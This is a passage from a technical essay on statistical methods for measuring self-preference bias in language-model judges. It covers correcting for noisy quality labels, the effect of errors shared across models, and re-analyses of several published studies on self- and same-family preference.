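Errors may also be more common in one direction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of positive labels $p$ that an imperfect rater will report:

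$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the true win rate, $q_1$ is the chance that the rater recognises a win, and $q_0$ is the chance that it recognises a loss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias for a rater with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. This rater would record a true win rate of 70% as 72%, which is 2 points too high. If the true rate is above 75%, the recorded rate is too low.

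Solving the formula for $\theta$ undoes the error:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the first example it gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.70, the true rate. To find $q_0$ and $q_1$, the tester has to check the measure against trusted labels on a sample of questions. The correction also widens the margin of error. Dividing by 0.6 turns ±4 points into ±6.7, and uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$ widens it further.

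*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one estimate of the error rates to every model can reverse a comparison if the rates differ between models. Suppose models A and B are both perfect judges, and their own answers truly win 70% and 66% of the time. If the measure gets 20% of A's questions wrong and 10% of B's, it records win rates of 62.0% and 62.8%. Correcting both for the average error rate of 15% gives 67.1% and 68.3%. B then appears to write better answers than A, and A appears to overrate itself by 2.9 points while B appears to underrate itself by 2.3.

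### Counting only the questions the judge's answer lost

The harmful self-preference rate is more sensitive still, because it is a share of a small group of questions and label errors collect in that group. With the same 20% error rate, these are the results for a perfect judge on 100 questions:

| Judge's true win rate | Real losses in the group | Wins mislabelled as losses | Apparent harmful rate |
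|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 70% | 24 | 14 | 37% |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 69% |

When the measure mislabels one of the judge's wins as a loss, it counts a correct verdict as harmful. A model that writes better answers has more wins that can be mislabeled and fewer real losses to dilute them, so its apparent harmful rate rises even if its judging doesn't change. At a 90% win rate, the perfect judge has a higher apparent harmful rate than the 50% of a judge that tosses a coin. Label errors can therefore make a strong model look like what Roytburg and colleagues call a "narcissist", even after the tester has corrected for quality.

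This matters for the finding by Chen, Wei and colleagues that larger Qwen judges had higher harmful rates. But they used answer keys, and a wrong key does less damage than a mislabelled pair. If both models answer correctly, a wrong key marks both as wrong, and the question drops out of the harmful rate. The wrong key creates a false loss for the judge only when the opponent gives the same wrong answer as the key.

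*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can write code with a given running time, points out that a wrong label lowers every model's score at once, so much of its effect disappears when the tester compares two models. Assuming that each model had its own set of bad labels inflated the random variation in the difference between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

Even a small error rate in the answer key can matter when the judge is very accurate. Suppose a test has 500 four-option questions and the key is wrong on 3% of them. The opponent is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options. A judge that answers 90% of the questions correctly has about 29 real losses, where it is wrong and the opponent is right, and about 2 false losses, where it is right but the key wrongly credits the opponent. Even perfect judging would then give it a harmful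 rate of 6%. A judge that answers 98% correctly has about 6 real losses and 2 false ones, which raises that rate to 25%.

On mathematics questions without multiple-choice options, an opponent is less likely to give the same wrong answer as the answer key. Errors in the key alone are therefore unlikely to explain a harmful rate as high as Qwen2.5-72B's 86% on MATH500. A scoring program that rejects correct answers because of their format is a greater risk, since it can lower the judge's score without affecting the opponent's.

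Answer keys differ in how many errors they contain. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad labels in seven benchmarks, some with factual answers and some with preference labels. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items and flagged an item if stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with its label. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Those rates, applied to the 874 items they flagged and the roughly 18,000 they didn't, imply that 6% to 7% of all the items were bad. Some benchmarks had copied errors unchanged from older ones, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

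Even those figures depend on a proxy, because Land and Bikel decided which labels were wrong by having GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake on an item, the method could count a correct label as an error.

### How bad would the measure have to be?

A tester who doesn't know the reliability can turn the question round and ask how unreliable the measure would have to be to produce the whole result. If the measure gives no extra credit to the judge's answers ($\kappa = 0$), the observed gap $D$ between the two groups on the measure equals the true gap $\Delta$. The observed slope is $b = \beta\lambda$. Setting $\gamma$ to zero and solving for $\lambda$ gives the break-even reliability:

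$$\lambda^* = \frac{bD}{\hat\gamma + bD}.$$

The raw gap is the difference between the marks the judge gives its own answers and those it gives the others. The break-even reliability is the fraction of that gap that the regression attributes to quality. If that is half the gap, the break-even reliability is 0.5.

Suppose the estimate is 0.30, the slope is 0.6 and the measured gap is 0.5. The break-even reliability is then 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. If the real reliability is 0.8, random error explains only part of the finding, and the corrected self-preference is 0.225. The measure might also underrate the judge's answers, but at that reliability it would have to do so by 0.3 to explain the rest. The tester can look for an error that large, for instance by having experts rate some of the answers again.

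The formula only makes sense when the estimate and the gap are both positive. If the judge's answers score lower than the others on the measure, random error pulls the estimate down, so it can't explain a positive estimate.

For a difference in win rates, the break-even error rate, at which the measure's errors would explain the whole gap, is the apparent gap divided by $2w-1$, where $w$ is the win rate the judge gives itself. Suppose a judge gives itself a 70% win rate and the measure gives it 62%. The judge's figure could be correct if the measure is wrong 20% of the time. If a check shows that the measure is wrong only 5% of the time, the true win rate is about 63.3%, and 6.7 points of the 8-point gap remain.

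The same approach casts doubt on the bias of 0.52 that Wataoka and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they compared its verdicts with human votes. Suppose instead that GPT-4 had no self-preference and simply picked the wrong answer on a random 5.1% of comparisons, while the voters were wrong on a random 7.7%. If GPT-4's answers were truly better 94.4% of the time, the expected counts would be:

| | Published count | Expected with no self-preference |
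|---|---|---|
| Both preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 1,851 |
| Only GPT-4 preferred its answer | 160 | 160 |
| Only the voter preferred GPT-4's answer | 108 | 109 |
| Both preferred the other answer | 118 | 118 |

The close match doesn't show that GPT-4 was unbiased, because the explanation has three adjustable numbers and the four counts have a fixed total, so some values were likely to fit. But an error rate of 7.7% is not especially high for anonymous visitors to a website, and it would be enough to produce a measured bias of 0.52 even if GPT-4 had none. The published counts can't show whether GPT-4 was biased without separate evidence of how accurate the votes were.

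The tester needs at least two ratings of each answer to find a measure's actual reliability. If the two ratings are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between the ratings within each group equals the reliability of one rating. Averaging several ratings increases reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni note that a scale of six items, each with a reliability of 0.4, has a reliability of 0.8. Both calculations fail if the raters make the same mistakes.

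### When measures share their mistakes

Suppose 60% of the variation in each of two measures comes from true quality, 30% from errors they share, and 10% from errors unique to each. The measures correlate at 0.9, so the tester concludes that their reliability is 0.9, when it is 0.6. For the unbiased judge in the first example, both measures give a false self-preference of 0.16, so the second seems to confirm the first. Correcting for a reliability of 0.9 reduces the false self-preference only to 0.13. Agreement between two measures is good evidence only if their errors are different.

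Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42.3% on the first leaderboard and 60% on Helm, compared with the 12.7% and 33.3% expected if models picked among the wrong options at random.

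Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

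Kim and colleagues then used a model's answers as the key for marking other models. Wrong answers that matched the key earned credit, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied it, in some cases especially those from the same company. Right answers earned no credit where the key was wrong, which lowered the scores of more accurate models. In the notation above, a measure like this has a different $\kappa$ for each model it marks.

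Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't rise simply because two models were both accurate. Theirs, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, based on the probabilities they give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. (This $\kappa_p$ is unrelated to the $\kappa$ above.) For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42.

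The team gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, once with options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate accuracy and similarity. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 41%.

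Across all nine judges, the average correlation between the marks and similarity was 0.84. Much of that was because better models were more similar to the judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. As derived above, this control is weak because accuracy with options is only a stand-in for accuracy without them, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect correct answers that the stand-in missed. Goel and colleagues also say they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

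In a separate analysis of 130 models, models of similar accuracy from different developers made more similar mistakes the more accurate they were. If this trend continues, replacing a panel of judges with stronger models could make each judge more accurate but their votes less independent of one another.

A simple formula shows what shared errors cost a panel. If $k$ members' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of

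$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the reference. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

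More members would not have helped much, because no panel with that correlation can be worth more than about 2.6 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) got a similar result when it used a panel to check product data for online shops. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes, with an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

Shared errors therefore limit how far a panel can raise $\lambda$. If each member has a reliability of 0.6, averaging nine members with independent errors gives a reliability of 0.93 and reduces the false bias in the first example from 0.16 to 0.03. With Kohli's correlation, the panel's reliability reaches only 0.77 and the false bias falls only to 0.09.

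The highest correlation, 0.56, was among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three of the newest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it on 400 pairs of answers with preference labels from RewardBench. Each model agreed with the labels 91% to 93% of the time, but pairs of models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula, their three votes are worth 1.4 independent votes. The same paper found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models.

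Label errors could account for some of the correlation between the judges' errors. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better answer appears to make the same mistake. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent errors on 3.3% of the pairs, each would appear to be 92% accurate and their errors would correlate at 0.56. Land and Bikel's audit, which included the same benchmark, suggests that 5% is possible.

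Hossain and colleagues tested their estimate against label errors, and flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed it. But that result is for the ten small judges, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference. Label errors are also a less plausible explanation for the result on their second dataset, of safety comparisons, where about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong. Kohli's result is less vulnerable, since a majority of 100 people is unlikely to reflect one labeller's mistake. Label errors also affect the studies by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, because accurate models will agree with each other wherever the answer key is wrong. Models clearly share errors, but how much more the strongest ones share remains uncertain.

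The measure can also share errors with the judge under test, which makes the judge look fairer than it is, as with the biased panel in the DBG example. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of cases and the older test detects 50%. If their results among infected people correlate at 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96% of cases.

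Comparing judges is safer if they all share errors with the measure to a similar degree. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that differences in detection rates were strongly biased only when one test shared errors with the reference and the other didn't. A panel that includes a Google model would create that imbalance if it shared errors with Google's Gemma judges but not with the Qwen ones.

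*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the correction methods it tried performed poorly when the test and the reference shared errors. Models that estimate shared errors need several different measures of the same cases. Still, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independent errors was much better than treating an imperfect reference as perfect. A tester with only one measure should still correct for its random errors and report how large a shared error would overturn the result.

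## Repeating the analysis with a second quality measure

The most direct test of proxy robustness is to repeat the analysis with a different quality measure. The test is informative only if the rest of the analysis stays the same.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester should first decide which quantity to compare and how to treat ties and reversed verdicts. The second measure will often cover fewer questions than the first, because labels cost money. In that case, the tester should recompute the first estimate on the smaller set and compare the two estimates there.

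Suppose a judge and a rival model answer the same 400 questions, and exactly one of them is right on each. The judge prefers its own answer on 61% of the questions. Its answer is correct on 52%, and human voters prefer it on 59%. Its self-preference is 9 points when measured against the answer key and 2 points when measured against the votes. The judge's 61% appears in both estimates, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. The 7-point difference comes entirely from questions on which the voters preferred the wrong answer.

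Suppose there are 92 such questions. On 60, the judge's choice matched only the voters' preference, and on the other 32, it matched only the key. The difference is 28 questions out of 400, or 7 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5. If the tester had used a separate set of 400 questions for each measure, and the judge disagreed with each measure on a quarter of them, the margin would be about 7 points, and the same difference could be noise.

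Swapping the quality measure also changes which questions count toward a harmful rate. It is therefore useful to report the rate on only the questions that are losses for the judge under both measures. In an earlier example, a perfect judge that truly won 90% of the time had an apparent harmful rate of 69%, because the measure was wrong on 20% of questions. With two such measures whose errors are independent, the rate on the shared losses would be 36%. That is still far from the true rate of zero, and the shared losses may be the easier cases, so this figure should supplement the two separate rates.

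The two measures should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons. For example, an answer key and human votes make a good pair, but two panels of language models make a poor one.

Two noisy quality measures can agree on a false result even when their errors are unrelated, because random error in either one can make a judge that writes good answers look biased. Where possible, the second measure should be more reliable than the first, for instance because more people rate each answer. If the estimated bias is smaller with the more reliable measure, noise probably produced part of the first estimate.

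A tester with two noisy measures, $M_1$ and $M_2$, can also use them together. Within each group of answers (the judge's own and the others), this ratio recovers the true slope for the judge's marks $S$:

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(S, M_2)}{\operatorname{cov}(M_1, M_2)}.$$

The covariances measure how much two quantities vary together, and random errors drop out of them if the errors are independent. The tester then multiplies $\beta$ by the gap between the groups on $M_1$ and subtracts the result from the gap in marks. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.6, this method would reduce the false self-preference from 0.16 to zero. Economists call $M_2$ an instrumental variable. The method fails if $M_2$ shares errors with $M_1$ or with the judge. A panel that makes the same mistakes as the judge would give too steep a slope, which could hide real self-preference.

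### Reporting every combination

Analysis choices other than the quality measure can also change the result. A specification curve shows how the result varies across all of these choices. The tester lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. For example, two quality measures, three ways of handling reversed verdicts and an optional adjustment for length give 12 estimates. If the six that use human labels are the six lowest, the quality measure matters more than the other choices.

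The 12 estimates don't count as 12 confirmations, because they come from the same answers and share many errors. The tester should also settle the list before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester could easily fill the curve with small variations on whichever choice gave the preferred answer.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) estimated same-family preference under 72 combinations of analysis choices, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. Every estimate was positive, but they ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 percentage points, with a median of 10.5. The team's main estimate of 6.7 was in the lowest quarter. None of the combinations varied the quality measure, so the results cannot show whether the finding is proxy-robust.

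### Replacing human raters with models from another company

Spiliopoulou and colleagues did change the quality measure. They had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each answer 596 prompts, for 5,364 answers in total. Each model then scored every answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained people rated each answer on the same scales, and their average served as the first measure, $M$. The team collected the answers and model scores in November 2024, so the models are now old.

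Their full regression has a few more terms than the version given earlier:

$$S = a_j + \beta_j M + \gamma_j\cdot\text{own} + \phi\cdot\text{family} + d + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the leniency of judge $j$, $\beta_j$ is how closely its marks follow the human ratings, and $\gamma_j$ is its self-preference. $\phi$ is same-family preference, which applies to other models from the judge's developer, and $d$ allows for some qualities receiving higher marks than others.

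Measured against human ratings, the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average marks fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about that far apart, so a bias of this size could decide which ranked higher.

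For the second measure, the team used the marks from one family of judges as the reference for the other judges. For example, they could use the average mark from the three Claude judges as $M$ and test only the GPT, Llama and Mistral judges. They also removed Claude's answers from that analysis, since the Claude judges' marks for their own family would be suspect.

The team describes the new estimates as "qualitatively similar" and names no judge whose result changed. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, Llama 3 8B still marked itself down, and the rest showed little self-preference. Same-family preference remained substantial for GPT and Claude. The main findings therefore kept their signs, but the team showed the estimates in a chart and gave no figures for the change in size. Removing a family also changes the sample, so a stricter comparison would repeat the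 human-rated analysis on each reduced set of answers.

This is one of the better checks in the literature, but both measures are noisy, and noise could push both sets of estimates the same way. Agreement among the human raters gives a rough idea of the noise. Krippendorff's α is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It averaged 0.28 here, even though all three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time. α can be low despite frequent agreement when most answers get high marks, as they did here. If three raters each gave the top mark to a random 95% of answers, all three would agree 86% of the time, but α would be about zero.

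Averaging three raters helps. If α is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of $3\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, which is 0.54 when α is 0.28. The team also had a more expert group rate 210 of the answers, which offers a second check:

| Quality | All three raters agreed | α | Implied reliability of the average | Correlation with expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
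| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The correlations with the experts are lower than the implied reliabilities throughout. One reason could be that members of the first group shared some mistakes, which α can't detect. The team reports that the raters were 91% accurate against the experts, but counted any rating between the lowest and highest of three expert ratings as accurate.

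With a reliability of 0.54 and a true slope of 0.8, random error alone would produce a false self-preference of 0.02 in a judge whose answers were truly about 0.05 better than the others'. A gap of 0.05 is large when most averages lie within 0.10 of each other, but the best models could have one. Random error would also make the weakest models appear to mark themselves down, as Llama 3 8B did. When the team removed the weakest models, the remaining biases shrank slightly, which fits this explanation because the gaps in quality also shrank. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability in the human ratings can inflate their estimates.

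Some of the results don't fit the random-error explanation, however. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured itself, and random error wouldn't cause that unless its answers were better than average. When the team analysed each quality separately, the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out most on logical correctness, where the raters agreed fairly well. Random error should have its largest effect on qualities where the raters often disagreed, unless the models hardly differed on them.

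Llama 3 8B judged itself harshly mostly on faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to the text it is given. The human raters saw almost no difference between models on this, so there was no measured gap for random error to distort. Either Llama 3 8B was too severe, as the team suspects, or it noticed unsupported claims that people missed. The second measure doesn't show which is true, because Llama 3 8B could also have noticed unsupported claims that the other companies' models missed.

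### Two corrections for the same résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) corrected one set of verdicts in two ways. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for each of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Each model then judged which of two versions of the same résumé was stronger. The team put the versions in random order but didn't repeat each comparison with the order reversed.

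The six larger judges chose their own version over the human-written one more than 96% of the time, a raw gap of over 92 percentage points. The team calls this gap statistical parity bias, another name for a violation of demographic parity. They then corrected for quality using equal opportunity, as Wataoka and colleagues had.

The first correction used human labels. For each of three judges, three people compared 30 of the judge's summaries with the human-written originals. All three judges chose their own summary every time, including when people preferred the original, so each had a bias of 100 points, the maximum. The team notes that the sample was small. The cases that matter most are those in which people preferred the original, and there may have been few of them. If there were six, a judge with a true harmful rate of 70% would still have a 12% chance of picking its own summary all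 six times.

The people and the judges also answered different questions. The judges had to say which candidate's résumé was stronger. The people rated the summaries for clarity, fluency and conciseness, among other things, and then picked the one that better represented the original résumé. A summary full of impressive skills could do better on the judges' question than on the people's.

The second correction was a regression on features of the text. It adjusted for such things as word length, tone and punctuation, and for the overlap between the summary and the rest of the résumé, as measured by BLEU and similar metrics. The coefficient for authorship, $\beta_1$, then converts to a bias of

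$$\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{1+e^{\beta_1}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_1}}.$$

For GPT-4o, $\beta_1$ was 2.709. This means that if its own summary and the human one had the same measured features, it would pick its own 94% of the time and the human one 6%, a bias of 88 percentage points.

The headline range changed between versions of the paper. In an abstract published in October 2025, Xu and colleagues gave self-preference rates of 68% to 92%. A longer version, which cites work from 2026, gives 68% to 88%. Its appendix has another table with the same title and listed controls but different coefficients, which work out to 67% to 82%. The sign and the ordering of the large judges are the same in both tables, so the changes don't undermine the main claim. But each range depends on particular analysis choices, and a specification curve would have shown the results together.

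The appendix also has a more informative test. In the main experiment, the models wrote summaries from the whole résumé and could include skills and qualifications that the applicant had left out of theirs. The team therefore repeated the experiment with models that only polished the applicant's own summary, under instructions not to add or remove anything. These are the biases in percentage points, calculated from the published coefficients:

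| Judge | New summary, main table | New summary, appendix | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83 | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68 | 67 | 63 |

All six judges still strongly favoured their own versions, but GPT-4o fell from first to fifth in the bias ranking. Its bias may have fallen because its polished summaries no longer had better content than the originals, or because they contained less of its own style. The experiment changes both at once. The judges may also have had good reason to prefer polished writing, since polishing is meant to improve it.

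When the rival summary came from another model, the two corrections disagreed more:

| Judge and rival | Raw gap | Corrected with human labels (95% interval) | Corrected with text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama | 68 | 20.4 (−22.2 to 38.9) | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | 28 | 3.0 (−0.9 to 9.6) | 9 |
| GPT-4o against Llama | 46 | −1.0 (−1.9 to 0.0) | 2 (not significant) |
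| Llama against GPT-4o | Positive | 12.9 (12.4 to 13.4) | −5 (not significant) |

Only DeepSeek-V3 favours itself significantly when quality is measured by the text features, and only Llama does when it is measured by the human labels. The 1-point-wide interval for Llama must be an artefact, because changing one verdict among 30 pairs would move a rate of agreement by at least 3 points. An interval that narrow can't reflect the uncertainty from using so few résumés. There are probably too few human labels to draw any conclusions about these four comparisons.

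The text features have a different problem, which is visible in the raw verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, and GPT-4o chose its own over DeepSeek-V3's only 31% of the time. Those rates add up to 95%, so the verdicts don't show the contradiction that Panickssery and colleagues found. Both judges preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries, GPT-4o slightly more often. Yet in the regression, DeepSeek-V3 appears to favour itself by 9 points and GPT-4o to undervalue itself by 13. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-V3's summaries appealed to both judges in some way that the text features didn't measure.

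### Using the other judges as the measure

When a tester has no outside measure of quality, the other judges can provide one. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, which made 9,312 judgements. An answer got 1 point of support for a win, and half a point for a tie or if the judge changed its verdict when the order changed.

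To look for same-family preference, the team compared the support that each judge gave its own family's answers with the support it gave the other families' answers. They call this the row-wise comparison because each judge is a row in their table. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge's difference was −0.004. These differences measure raw same-family preference, which is mixed with answer quality. Across the four families, they had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers.

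The column-wise comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.076 more than the other three judges, which gave them 0.544 on average. This extra support, or lift, was also 0.076 for Yi, whose answers got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Using the other judges as the quality measure halved Qwen's apparent bias and revealed one for Yi.

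A weakness of this measure is that support is zero-sum, so a judge that gives extra support to its own family must take it from the others. Suppose all four families write equally good answers, and three of the judges each give their own family an extra 0.06 by taking 0.02 from every other family. The fourth judge is unbiased and gives its own family 0.50, but the other three give that family only 0.48. The fourth family then has a lift of 0.02 that comes entirely from the other judges' favouritism.

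If each judge takes its extra support evenly from the other families, the general formula is

$$\text{lift}_f = g_f + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\bar g_{\text{others}},$$

where $g_f$ is the judge's actual favouritism towards its own family and $\bar g_{\text{others}}$ is the average favouritism of the other three judges towards theirs. Solving it for all four families at once gives the last column here:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Published lift | Favouritism by the formula |
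|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.069 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.013 |

Three of the families still show clear favouritism, but Llama's falls by more than half. The published interval for its lift was 0.007 to 0.060, and subtracting the 0.021 that comes from the other judges would shift that interval to include zero. The team found Llama's lift significant, but they tested whether it could have arisen if no judge favoured any family, not whether it could have arisen if the Llama judge was fair and the others were biased.

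Differences in the judges' skill can also create a lift. A Yi judge that chose at random would give every family 0.50 and so have a lift of 0.079, slightly more than the real Yi judge's. The real one reversed 53% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, so part of its lift may come from failing to detect that Yi's answers were weaker. The Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four, and its family wrote the strongest answers, so part of its lift may come from identifying good answers that the other judges missed. Gemma is the clearest case of favouritism, because poor judging alone wouldn't raise support for below-average answers above 0.50.

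The team then added controls to a regression to check whether quality could explain the lifts. The coefficient for same-family judgements was 0.270 without controls, so sharing a family multiplied the odds of support by about 1.31. It rose to 0.301 with controls for the strength of each family, similarity of style, length and several other variables.

For an independent check, three people with graduate training in language research compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The team excluded one person for poor agreement and other signs of careless work, under criteria it had set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and the team could match 248 of those to verdicts from all four judges. On those 248 pairs, the coefficient was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. Most of the increase from the original 0.270 to 0.382 therefore came from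 using a different set of pairs, not from adding the labels.

The design made a large change in the same-family coefficient almost impossible, so the move from 0.370 to 0.382 is weaker evidence of proxy robustness than it looks. Take a pair with one answer by Qwen and one by Yi, and suppose people preferred Qwen's. All four judges compare the pair, so the Qwen judge shares a family with the better answer and the Yi judge shares a family with the worse one. Every pair balances in this way, so the human labels have no correlation with whether the judge and the answer share a family. In an ordinary linear regression, adding the labels would not change the same-family coefficient. In the logistic regression that the team used, adding any useful predictor tends to raise the other coefficients slightly, which could account for the whole change.

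The same labels could support a stricter test, using only the pairs in which people preferred the other family's answer. The test would compare how often the same-family judge and the remaining judges chose the answer people rejected. If the same-family judge is biased, it should choose that answer more often than the remaining judges do. If it is just better at recognising its family's good answers, its extra support for them should appear mainly on pairs where people preferred them too.

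### Controls that remove part of the effect

Awuni and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own family because its writing is familiar. They recorded the probability each judge assigned to each token (a word or part of one) in each answer. On average, this probability was about twice as high when the text came from the judge's own family. When the team added these probabilities to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

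Attributing 61% of the apparent preference to quality would be a mistake, because the likelihood of a text depends on the judge. It describes how the judge relates to the answer, whereas a quality measure gives an answer one value whoever judges it. Familiarity is also a plausible way for shared origin to produce extra support. If a judge gives its family a 10-point advantage, and 6 of those points come from familiar wording, the family still gets 10 undeserved points on a leaderboard. Controlling for familiarity answers a causal question by isolating the 4 points that would remain if all the texts were equally familiar.

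The team describes the 61% fall as an association, and familiarity may not cause that share of the effect. Something else could make a family's text both more predictable and more appealing to its judge, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients whatever the causes. The likelihoods also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. The team suggests an experiment that varies how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. The rewriting experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues came close to doing this.

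The text features in the résumé study are harder to classify. Good tone and sentence length may make a summary better, but they may also be what a judge likes about its own writing. Controlling for them can remove some real self-preference while leaving differences in content uncorrected, so the result could be wrong in either direction. For each control, a tester can ask whether the model's authorship determines the feature and whether the judge might be responding to it without good reason. If both are likely, the tester should leave the control out of the main estimate and can add it in a second estimate to see how the result changes.

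Length often raises this question, but it hardly changed the estimates of self-preference in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. Judges gave longer answers higher marks, but that link nearly disappeared once the regression included the human ratings.

### Reading a disagreement

When two measures give different estimates on the same questions, either one of them is wrong or they measure different qualities. In the example at the start of this section, self-preference was 9 points when measured with the answer key and 2 points when measured with human votes, and the whole difference came from 92 questions. The tester can ask experts to read those questions without knowing who wrote the answers or what either measure recorded.

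The experts might find that many of the judge's correct answers were marked wrong in the key because of their format. Most of the 9 points would then come from errors in the key, and the tester should correct it and run the analysis again. The experts might instead confirm that the key was right, but find that voters had favored the judge's answers because they were easier to follow. Both estimates would then be valid, since the judge overrates its own answers by 9 points if the aim is correctness and by 2 if the aim is to predict what users like.

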